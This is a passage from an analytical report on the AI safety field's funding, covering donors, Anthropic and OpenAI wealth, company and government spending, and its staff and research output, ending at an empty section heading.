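- Astralis spoke of "mobilizing" about $100 million in 2026, whereas making $100 million in grants was its goal for 2027.
- AISTOF's $40 million comes from private communications. Trace, Manifund's own grants database, estimates $25 million.

Adding up the rows also counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another that then makes grants. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $2 million to Lightcone Commons. Even if every dollar from Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund were already counted elsewhere in the table, removing that money would cut the 2026 sum by only $68 million, or 4%, which is less than the effect of a 50% error in Longview's figure.

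Manifund's table leaves out some donors, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million in 2021, more than the table's total for 2025, and made $7.08 million in grants to others in 2025. In total, donors probably gave more than $500 million in 2025 and will probably commit between $1.5 billion and $2 billion in 2026, but the records aren't complete enough to support figures to the nearest million.

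### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

A much larger sum may come from people who own shares in AI companies. While a company is private, its founders and employees can be very wealthy on paper but have few chances to sell their shares. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, they can sell their shares or give them away, usually after a waiting period.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some employees have pledged shares too, and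 the company has promised to match their donations, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

The founders' pledge was worth more than five times as much in November as in January, though none of them had promised a larger share of their wealth. In January, Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which would make 80% of all seven fortunes about $21 billion. The pledge could shrink just as quickly, since it would fall by about $7.5 billion for each $100 billion drop in Anthropic's value.

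The shares fell below their initial price within a week of the listing, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The article notes that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, and cites a TechCrunch estimate of $156 billion for all the commitments by Anthropic and its staff. That figure is a possible future value, not money already paid out.

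None of these pledges is specifically for AI safety, and global health and animal charities are hoping for the money too. But some of the new donors already have ties to effective altruism. According to a Financial Times count cited by Dagens PS, more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through the EA group Giving What We Can.

OpenAI's wealth would reach charity mainly through its foundation. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of those holdings. OpenAI has not yet gone public, and Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reported in November that the listing was now expected in 2027.

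### How much of it could reach AI safety?

The best-known estimate comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. She added up three pools of money using valuations from May and assumed that their owners would want to spend 10% a year, a calculation she called "napkin math".

1. OpenAI Foundation: $850 billion × 26% = about $220 billion.
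2. Anthropic's founders: $900 billion × 13% ownership × 80% pledged = about $90 billion.
3. Anthropic's employees: about $60 billion, which she scaled up from an earlier estimate made at a lower valuation.

The total is about $370 billion, so spending 10% of it a year would come to $37 billion. She then supposed that the companies' valuations doubled and that donors spent 15% a year, which she said would bring annual spending close to $100 billion, though those assumptions give about $111 billion. For comparison, all charitable giving in the United States is around $600 billion a year.

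Ransohoff's $37 billion estimate covers gifts to every cause, from medical research to poverty, so quoting it as future AI safety money would be a serious mistake. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate the safety portion. The model starts with similar assets and estimates how much the owners can turn into cash, how much of that they will give away each year, and how much of the giving will go to AI safety, strictly defined. It then estimates how much the field could use responsibly.

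| | Ransohoff | PierreChuzeville, base case |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $221.5 billion |
| Anthropic founders | $90 billion | $78.3 billion |
| Anthropic employees | $60 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Total assets | $370 billion | $310.7 billion |
| Giving per year | $37 billion, all causes | $6.84 billion, strict AI safety, from 2028 |
| Usable by the field in 2028 | not estimated | $0.92 billion |

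The two authors roughly agree about the assets, and most of the difference between their asset figures comes from employees. Their final estimates are far apart because PierreChuzeville assumes that only about 2.2% of the assets will go to AI safety each year. New money rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 because, in the model, OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders can both sell far more shares that year. It then stays about level until 2035.

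The total depends heavily on the assumption about donors' priorities. In this estimate, Anthropic's founders supply $3.68 billion of the annual $6.84 billion, or 4.7% of their pool, while the OpenAI Foundation supplies $3.17 billion, or 1.4% of a pool nearly three times as large. If the foundation gave to safety at the founders' rate, it would contribute about $10.4 billion a year. If the founders cared more about malaria, the total could fall by billions. Nobody outside these groups knows what they will choose, and the donors may not have decided yet.

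Safety funding also depends on how much of Anthropic its founders own. PierreChuzeville calculates that each percentage point changes annual funding by about $326 million. If 80% of the founders' shares was worth $112 billion when Anthropic listed, all their shares were worth $140 billion, or about 9.3% of the company. This is well below the 13% that Ransohoff assumed, but the founders' shares were still worth more than Ransohoff estimated because Anthropic's valuation that day was higher.

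The estimate of $6.84 billion a year also includes no donations from Anthropic's employees, although the model counts their assets, so it could be too low if many of them give to safety. PierreChuzeville calls it a scenario model, not a forecast, which seems right given how much depends on two companies' share prices. Ransohoff says her own figure could prove too high if, for example, there were a collapse like FTX's.

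Several people have since repeated a number close to Ransohoff's, which makes it look better supported than it is. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said donors would give something like $40 billion a year if they spent 10% of their assets. The technology site TNW pointed out that this was essentially Ransohoff's model, repeated by the head of the organisation expected to benefit most. Berger said of his organisation's future size, "I think we have basically no idea".

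### Could the field use the money?

In PierreChuzeville's base case, the field uses only 13% of the $6.84 billion available in 2028. By the end of 2032, about $20 billion would either be left unspent or go into training people and building organisations. The field couldn't use all the money available in a year until 2033.

The model looks too pessimistic about the near future. It projects that the field will be able to use $0.92 billion in 2028, but Coefficient alone expects to commit more than that in 2026. It also starts from $0.22 billion for the whole field in 2025, well below Coefficient's $351 million. Part of the difference may come from a stricter definition of AI safety, and Coefficient's total includes multi-year commitments, so it overstates its grantees' annual spending. Still, if the starting point is too low, the model's estimate of when the field catches up could be far off.

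The underlying worry doesn't depend on the model. Ransohoff thinks American charities as a whole could easily take in another $50 billion a year, but doubts there are enough projects that these particular donors would find compelling. Fifty billion dollars a year would pay for 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress, which spends about $10 million a year. Kumar Garg, whose non-profit matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

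Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without another hire this money would usually sit in an account. Coefficient has an obvious reason to stress the shortage when recruiting, but the staffing figures are consistent with its claim. Manifund estimates that about 140 full-time-equivalent staff handle the whole $1.85 billion for 2026, or roughly $13 million each. AISTOF has about one full-time person for an expected $40 million.

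There are plenty of applicants for small grants. A funding round by grantmaking.ai, a project within Manifund, drew 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but there was only enough money to fund 33. So good small projects still go without funding while large donors struggle to find places to give tens of millions of dollars. This is partly because checking a $30,000 grant can take a grantmaker nearly as long as checking a much larger one.

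Coefficient Giving has responded by making bigger grants, making them faster and helping to start new organisations. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In September it opened Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Coefficient says it will keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, but quicker decisions by fewer people must carry some risk of funding bad ones.

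Others think caution is the greater danger. *$1 billion is not enough*, an essay about the OpenAI Foundation, argues that the foundation should be spending tens of billions a year. It notes that an endowment would have to pay out 5% of its assets annually, but that this rule doesn't apply to the foundation's stake in OpenAI. Five percent of $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion a year, over four times what Manifund expects all its listed funders to give to AI safety in 2026. However, Coefficient had been making grants for more than a decade before it directed $1 billion in a single year, and the foundation's AI resilience team described itself as "still small" in August.

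Existing groups can use some of the money to grow. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a governance team and train at least 20 fellows annually. Grantees can also spend more without hiring, and Coefficient encourages them to ask for bigger budgets for computing power and competitive salaries. Extra computing power allows larger experiments, but higher salaries may mostly move the same researchers between employers unless more people enter the field.

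## What do companies and governments spend on AI safety, and how does that compare with spending on AI?

There is no audited figure for what frontier developers spend on safety, but it could be more than all donors give. Governments publish their AI safety budgets, most of which are small. In 2025, donors gave about $1 to AI safety for every $720 of capital spending by four big technology companies. The field looks tiny by that measure, but comparing it with research budgets or other charitable giving leads to quite different conclusions.

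### Why nobody knows what companies spend

Companies usually report their total spending on research and development in their accounts. They don't have to disclose how much of it went to safety, and a company that did so wouldn't have to follow a standard definition of safety.

Safety spending is hard to separate from other AI spending, even when a company reports it honestly. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It might have spent $90 million of that anyway, because customers want a model that follows instructions. The company could report $100 million of safety spending by counting the whole project, or $10 million by counting only the extra cost.

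Outside researchers' work can also serve both safety and performance. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They want to make the results of training easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance, which would appeal even to a developer with no interest in safety.

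Promises of computing power are even harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If a company's total computing power grew tenfold in that time, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. The company could also value the chips at their purchase price, at what customers would pay to rent them, or at what it could have earned by training another model on them.

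### What companies give to outsiders

Companies' gifts to outside researchers are easier to find, and the cash ones are small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023. Manifund found no new grantees of the fund in 2026 and thinks it is winding down. In September, Mercor, which supplies experts to help train AI models, promised $5 million for safety research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute.

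Gifts of computing power have much higher stated values. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing power "valued at $250 million" to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, at $50 million a year for five years. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. These sums are not equivalent to cash grants, because computing time and credits may cost a company much less to provide than it normally charges for them.

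NVIDIA's gift also shows why the definition of "safety" matters. Most of the computing power will go to the wider British safety and security research community, but some will support three named institutions. An Oxford-led laboratory is developing AI that learns and adapts alongside people, a laboratory led by University College London is exploring new open-source AI designs, and Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics. Such research could make AI safer, more capable or both. NVIDIA says the computing power is only for safety and security research, but someone will have to decide which experiments qualify.

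### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute has one of the clearest public budgets. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The department described the later money as enough to maintain current operations, but inflation would reduce its value. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's research budget. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, gets about six times as much.

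HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October, without specifying the period the money would cover. If the institute received it evenly over the three years from 2027/28, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Such incidents are close to the safety field's central worry, which is losing control of AI. Other "AI security" money in the Budget is for using AI to defend hospitals, power networks and similar infrastructure, rather than for making AI itself safe.

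The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round and funded 60. The backers listed in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* include British and foreign public bodies, AI companies and philanthropic funders. Two of the backers, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also appear in Manifund's list of donors, so adding the £27 million to Manifund's total would count some money twice.

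The United States spends much less on its equivalent of the British institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need.

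Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The official budgets suggest a bigger funding gap. At about $1.30 to the pound, the British institute's £60 million is $78 million, nearly eight times CAISI's $10 million.

The US government also funds AI safety work outside CAISI. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) run a joint programme that will pay for university research on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control, and making them resistant to attack. Neither DARPA's *AI Forge* nor NSF's *AI Forge* gives a total budget. Manifund reports that awards in the current round are about $1.5 million each for a year, so seven would exceed CAISI's budget. DARPA wants the research to make AI reliable enough for national security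 work, and both agencies hope it will speed up AI adoption. Safety researchers could use many of the results, even if they would rather slow adoption.

The EU AI Office is harder to compare with these bodies because it both enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models and promotes European AI. Only part of its budget would count as safety spending, even under a generous definition.

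### Safety giving and data centres

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, using figures compiled by the Financial Times, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. Dividing these sums by Manifund's totals for donors gives:

- 2025: $410 billion ÷ $566 million = about 720
- 2026: $725 billion ÷ $1.85 billion = about 390

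For every $100 of capital spending, donors therefore gave about 14 cents to AI safety in 2025 and may give about 26 cents in 2026. Safety giving is growing faster in percentage terms, but the gap in dollars is widening by more than $300 billion. The 2026 figure is fairly uncertain because it compares companies' plans with donors' plans. Without the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million, it would be about 22 cents.

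Adding the public money makes little difference. If we include the British institute's £60 million, CAISI's $10 million and a year of NVIDIA's pledge, the 2026 ratio is still about 1 to 360. Developers' own safety spending could change the ratio far more, but it is also the largest gap in the evidence. If they spent a combined $5 billion, a figure used only for illustration, the ratio would be about 1 to 106.

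A bigger problem with dividing one sum by the other is that they are spent on different things. Capital spending covers land, buildings and chips that last for years. The four companies also use these for web search, advertising, online shopping and renting computers to other businesses, so not all of the $725 billion is for AI. But the total leaves out the salaries of AI researchers and the spending of other companies that build data centres. The total is therefore a poor measure of the cost of developing AI, and we can't be sure whether it is too high or too low.

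Most safety grants pay for people, who need desks and some computing power but not large infrastructure. The cost of safety research also doesn't have to rise in step with the number of data centres. Once researchers have found a way to detect that a model is lying, developers can use it on a thousand copies of the model without paying to discover it again. Testing is a recurring cost, because every new model needs its own tests, and more capable models may need longer ones. Safety could reasonably cost far less than construction, but we can't conclude from this that one dollar for every 390 is enough.

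### Other comparisons

Comparing safety research with developers' other research would be fairer, but the figure for their safety spending is missing. Public research budgets and charitable giving are easier to compare, and the results vary widely.

| Safety money | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| Listed donors, 2025: $566 million | Capital spending by four companies: $410 billion | 1 to 720 |
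| Listed donors, 2026: $1.85 billion | Planned capital spending by the same companies: $725 billion | 1 to 390 |
| Listed donors, 2026: $1.85 billion | All charitable giving in the US: about $600 billion a year | 1 to 320 |
| CAISI: $10 million a year | US pledge for AI in science: $5 billion, if spread over ten years | 1 to 50 |
| AI Security Institute, 2026–2030: £240 million | AI funding from Britain's main research funder: £1.6 billion | 1 to 7 |
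| Coefficient Giving's listed AI and catastrophic-risk grants, 2025: $409 million | Its giving to all causes: over $1 billion | about 1 to 2.5 |
| AI security in Britain's 2026 Budget: over £415 million | The whole AI package: over £700 million | about 1 to 1.7 |

The £1.6 billion comes from the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* and covers the same four years as the institute's £240 million. Both sums are for public work on AI, and a lot of each goes on skilled people, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing safety spending with spending on data centres. If all of the additional £120 million arrived within those four years, the ratio would be about 1 to 4. The government isn't obviously neglecting safety if it spends £1 on testing and securing AI for every £4 to £7 on its main AI research programme.

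The American government looks less interested. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported the pledge in July, the same month lawmakers were discussing CAISI's $10 million. Spreading the $5 billion over ten years is a cautious assumption, since a shorter period would make CAISI's share even smaller. But CAISI is only one agency, and money from AI Forge would narrow the gap.

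Figures on charitable giving can be used to argue either that the world neglects AI safety or that effective altruists are obsessed with it. AI safety gets a tiny part of what people give to charity, most of which goes to causes such as churches, hospitals and universities. But Coefficient Giving appears to have put about 40% of its money into AI and catastrophic risks in 2025.

The British Budget looks better still for safety if all security spending counts, since most of the AI package goes to security. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, shows that this spending includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI tools to defend against cyberattacks and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in national infrastructure. The AI Security Institute gets £120 million, about a sixth of the package. The ratio of safety spending to the whole package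 is therefore 1 to 1.7 with all the security spending included, and about 1 to 6 with only the Institute's.

### Neglect and influence

These ratios help show how much effort society puts into a problem compared with the activity that causes it. If spending on AI keeps rising and safety budgets don't, researchers will have more systems to study and less money for each. Effective altruists also look for neglected problems because they expect additional money to achieve more there. That argument is weaker when a field has too few people who can use the money already available, which some of the largest AI safety donors say is true of AI safety.

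The ratio of 1 to 390 is a poor measure of relative influence because it includes spending that isn't meant to affect safety policy, such as Meta's spending on data centres. For a fight over a law, we should compare what each side spends on lobbying and campaigning, although Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richer side often fails in Washington. Inside a company, a few researchers might delay a model that cost billions to train if managers trust their judgement.

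Capital spending can still affect influence, since politicians may avoid rules that could drive investment away. The size of this effect depends on how much they fear losing that investment, which we can't work out from the ratio of the companies' budgets to those of safety groups.

Neither the British nor the American testing body has direct power to regulate AI companies. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on several recent models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, the American body. The British institute's larger budget may well have helped, since it pays for more testing staff.

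CAISI also had political problems that more money would not have solved. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new head in April after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested them beforehand but had little influence on the decision.

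The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, closer to the people who make decisions about AI. That could increase their influence even if the centre's budget stayed at $10 million.

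## How many people work on AI safety, and for whom?

The most detailed public count found about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 three years earlier. It probably misses many people in universities and AI companies, and a broader estimate is several thousand. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the field kept growing by 25% to 40% a year, the same method would have found roughly 1,400 to 1,500 people by September 2026.

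### Who employs the 1,100

Both counts are by Stephen McAleese, who published the newer one on LessWrong as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). He searched for organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, so two half-time researchers count as one. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, but calls each final number "an intuitive guess".

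He found about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy research, advocacy and forecasting. Sorting the organisations in his tables by type gives this rough breakdown:

| Employer | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frontier developers | 90 | 20 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 85 |
| Universities | 131 | 53 |
| Non-profits, start-ups and others | 332 | 331 |
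| **Sum** | **604** | **489** |

The largest technical teams are at Britain's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and Apart Research (30), a non-profit that runs research events. More than half of the technical organisations have five staff or fewer.

McAleese also gave each technical organisation a research area. Interpretability has 122 people, evaluation has 100 and the safety of large language models has 82. Another 190 work at organisations he labelled "miscellaneous", mostly because their research covers several areas. Only 11 are in AI control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it has the wrong goals. These figures are crude because each organisation gets a single label. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability researchers, for example, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts as miscellaneous.

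### How fast the field is growing

McAleese's 2022 count had 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The two counts are three years apart, so the average annual growth is:

Growth per year = (2025 count ÷ 2022 count)^(1/3) − 1

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year between counts | McAleese's fitted growth since 2010 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
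| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | not given |

At 40% a year the field would double about every two years, whereas at 21% it would take more than three and a half.

The fitted rates are lower partly because they cover a longer period, including a decade of slow growth before 2020. McAleese also simplified his model by assigning every organisation its present staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, when the company was new. This distorts the rates because it makes the early totals too high and leaves out later hiring, so the total can rise only when someone founds another organisation.

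McAleese's model showed about 50 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, but a reader who was around then remembered at most 30. McAleese agreed that his number was too high. His 2022 model had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, and it gave growth of 28% a year for technical staff.

The two counts probably overstate growth, because McAleese's 2025 list includes organisations he missed in 2022. The organisations on the new list that were founded by 2022 have 386 technical staff, well above the 300 he counted at the time. Starting from 386, the technical field grew by only about 16% a year. That figure is too low if the older organisations added staff after 2022, because 386 is their 2025 headcount.

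The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is even less reliable. McAleese counted about 4 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2022 and 25 in 2025. An employee told him that perhaps a quarter of the centre's staff deal specifically with the risks of very advanced AI, which would be about six people. He conceded that he may have overestimated the staff of some organisations like this. Still, interest in the subject has clearly grown. The number of researchers listing "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 to more than 300, though anyone can add the label.

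One of McAleese's readers pointed to data suggesting that the number of people working to make AI more capable is growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, technical safety staff may be a shrinking fraction of AI researchers even though their number is rising quickly.

### Whom the count misses

An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. The academic said that many university researchers do similar work without calling it AI safety, and that Chinese research institutes barely appear on the list. McAleese agreed. His method also leaves out researchers who split their time evenly between alignment and ordinary language-model research, although two of them should count as one full-time equivalent.

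Another reader noticed that McAleese kept raising his estimates for past years, apparently because he kept finding groups that had existed for some time. The reader suggested that if this pattern continued, the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than the current count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that finding more groups was one reason for the revisions, but that changing his model had also raised the early figures. The undercount may therefore be smaller than the reader thought.

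Some of the newest groups are missing too. Growth seems to level off in 2025, and one reader wondered whether the field was reaching its limit. McAleese explained that it was only September, so he had not yet added all of that year's new organisations.

80,000 Hours has a much higher estimate. It thinks "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, counting researchers at universities and the big AI companies, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, an online guide to the field. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. The field didn't necessarily grow tenfold in between, because many of the people working on "major AI risks" may not work on existential risk.

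So 1,100 is a reasonable estimate of the number of people at organisations that specialise in AI safety, and several thousand may be right for everyone who does related work. Not all of them are necessarily worried about human extinction, since McAleese's list includes groups such as the AI Now Institute, which is better known for its work on corporate power and the present-day harms of AI.

### Safety staff at frontier developers

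The count is probably least accurate for the companies themselves. Olson, the columnist who said the world's AI safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for their numbers. They declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work, according to the full column, republished in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

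It identified 373 people at the four companies, about 3.4% of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of them, almost three times McAleese's number for the company.

Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety work, which included keeping AI tools secure and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary safety fellows, and outsiders who take part in bug bounties, which pay people to find faults. These choices could make the total too high, but Glass.ai would also miss anyone whose public profile didn't mention safety.

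OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". That may be true, but it makes it hard to check whether the estimates are too low. If an engineer spends a fifth of her time making a model harder to misuse, only the company can say whether it counts her as one safety researcher, a fifth of one or none.

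McAleese's table lists 105 technical and policy staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none at xAI. Replacing them with Glass.ai's 373 people would raise his total from about 1,100 to 1,370, and the share of the field employed by frontier developers from about 10% to 28%. This substitution mixes two definitions of safety, but it suggests that the table makes the field look much more independent of the companies than it is.

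Teams can also shrink quickly. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left by August that year. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 20 members in 2023, so a few resignations could remove a large part of a team that size.

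A small team can do a lot when its company gives it what it needs. Olson mentions that about a dozen people, from a workforce of roughly 4,000, did most of the protein-folding research that won DeepMind's chief executive a share of a Nobel prize. She uses the example to make a different point, that companies get a lot of good publicity from small humanitarian projects.

### Staff at government institutes

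McAleese guessed that Britain's AI Security Institute had 75 safety staff in 2025, of whom 50 were technical. He put the European AI Office at 50 and the American centre then called CAISI at 10. These are not official figures, and the European office also does work largely unrelated to safety.

His figure of 10 for CAISI looks low. Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times CAISI's staff, but a ratio of 75 to 10 would normally be described as more than seven times. If the British figure is right and the ratio is only a little over three, CAISI had more than 20 people. Either number is small for a body meant to test the most advanced models of several companies.

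### Where new staff come from

Many people enter safety research through fellowships, training programmes in which newcomers usually work on a project with an experienced mentor. About 2,000 to 2,500 people will probably finish one in 2026, around twice as many as McAleese counted in the entire field a year earlier. A more speculative estimate is that 15 to 20 policy and governance programmes produce several hundred graduates a year. Some people may be counted in both estimates.

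Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, making them more selective than Ivy League universities. If all of them accepted 3%, filling 2,000 places would take about 67,000 applications. The number of applicants must be lower, because people apply to several programmes and some programmes accept a larger share. Even so, some fellowships take fewer people than they have room for.

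Much less is known about what happens to the graduates. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded a safety organisation. A tally across several programmes also found a rate of around 80%, though its author warned that it might be unreliable. MATS is unusually prestigious, so its graduates probably find jobs more easily than people who have completed a short online course.

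If 80% of all 2026 fellows found full-time work in the field, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, more than doubling McAleese's total. Nothing in his data suggests growth that fast. Many fellows may therefore leave the field, take jobs that he doesn't count, or do a second fellowship before finding a permanent post. Some were probably working in the field already.

Inexperience is one obstacle, because employers have few senior researchers who can supervise beginners and so look for people who can work independently from the start. Fellowships supply plenty of junior researchers but few of the research managers who could make use of them. Organisations also struggle to find experienced heads of operations, and without them may be unable to hire more researchers. Some of these jobs attract hundreds of applicants but go unfilled because none is suitable.

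Grantmakers are also scarce, with 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide, according to an estimate from spring 2026. Manifund's broader figure of about 140 covers all staff at the listed funders. Longview grew from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and growing much faster might mean making worse decisions.

Graduates who do find work can end up close to people with power. GovAI, which researches AI governance, says alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute in 2025. This list of selected destinations doesn't show how many people went to each or what they were able to do there.

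### How much AI research is about safety

Another way to measure the field is to count papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trained a machine-learning model to find safety research in a large collection of academic articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The annual number rose by 312% over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

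ETO's latest data, released in 2026, cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author and says that they make up 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. For AI research as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. The safety share is therefore:

56,000 ÷ 1,840,000 = about 3%

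Some of the rise from 2% to 3% may not be real, because between the two releases ETO changed its database and how it classifies research fields. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical uses of AI at about 10% of AI research.

Even 3% is an overestimate if safety means preventing loss of control or catastrophic misuse. ETO defines safety very broadly, and an earlier ETO analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, found clusters of papers on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. The 56,000 articles amount to more than 9,000 a year, or about 15 for each technical researcher on McAleese's list, so most of the authors must be people he didn't count.

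In ETO's data, Microsoft has 326 safety articles and the German engineering firm Robert Bosch has 93, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the top ten companies. Both publish much of their safety research on their own websites, so a database of academic articles may not include it.

A narrower count covers three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards. They put fairness, explainability and factual accuracy in separate categories, leaving 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2%. The share rose sharply after 2023:

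| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The narrower definition gives a higher share than ETO's because these conferences concentrate on the kind of AI that safety researchers study, while ETO also includes much applied work in other fields. It is still unclear exactly which papers count as safety research. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, and some of these may interest people who just want to understand or improve a model. Only nine papers are about AI control. The count leaves out blog posts, company reports and workshop papers, which are a large part of the field's output.

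Most of the recent growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety group, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full texts did, or about 16%. The search for links misses perhaps one in ten, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

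## How much of the profession comes from LessWrong and effective altruism?

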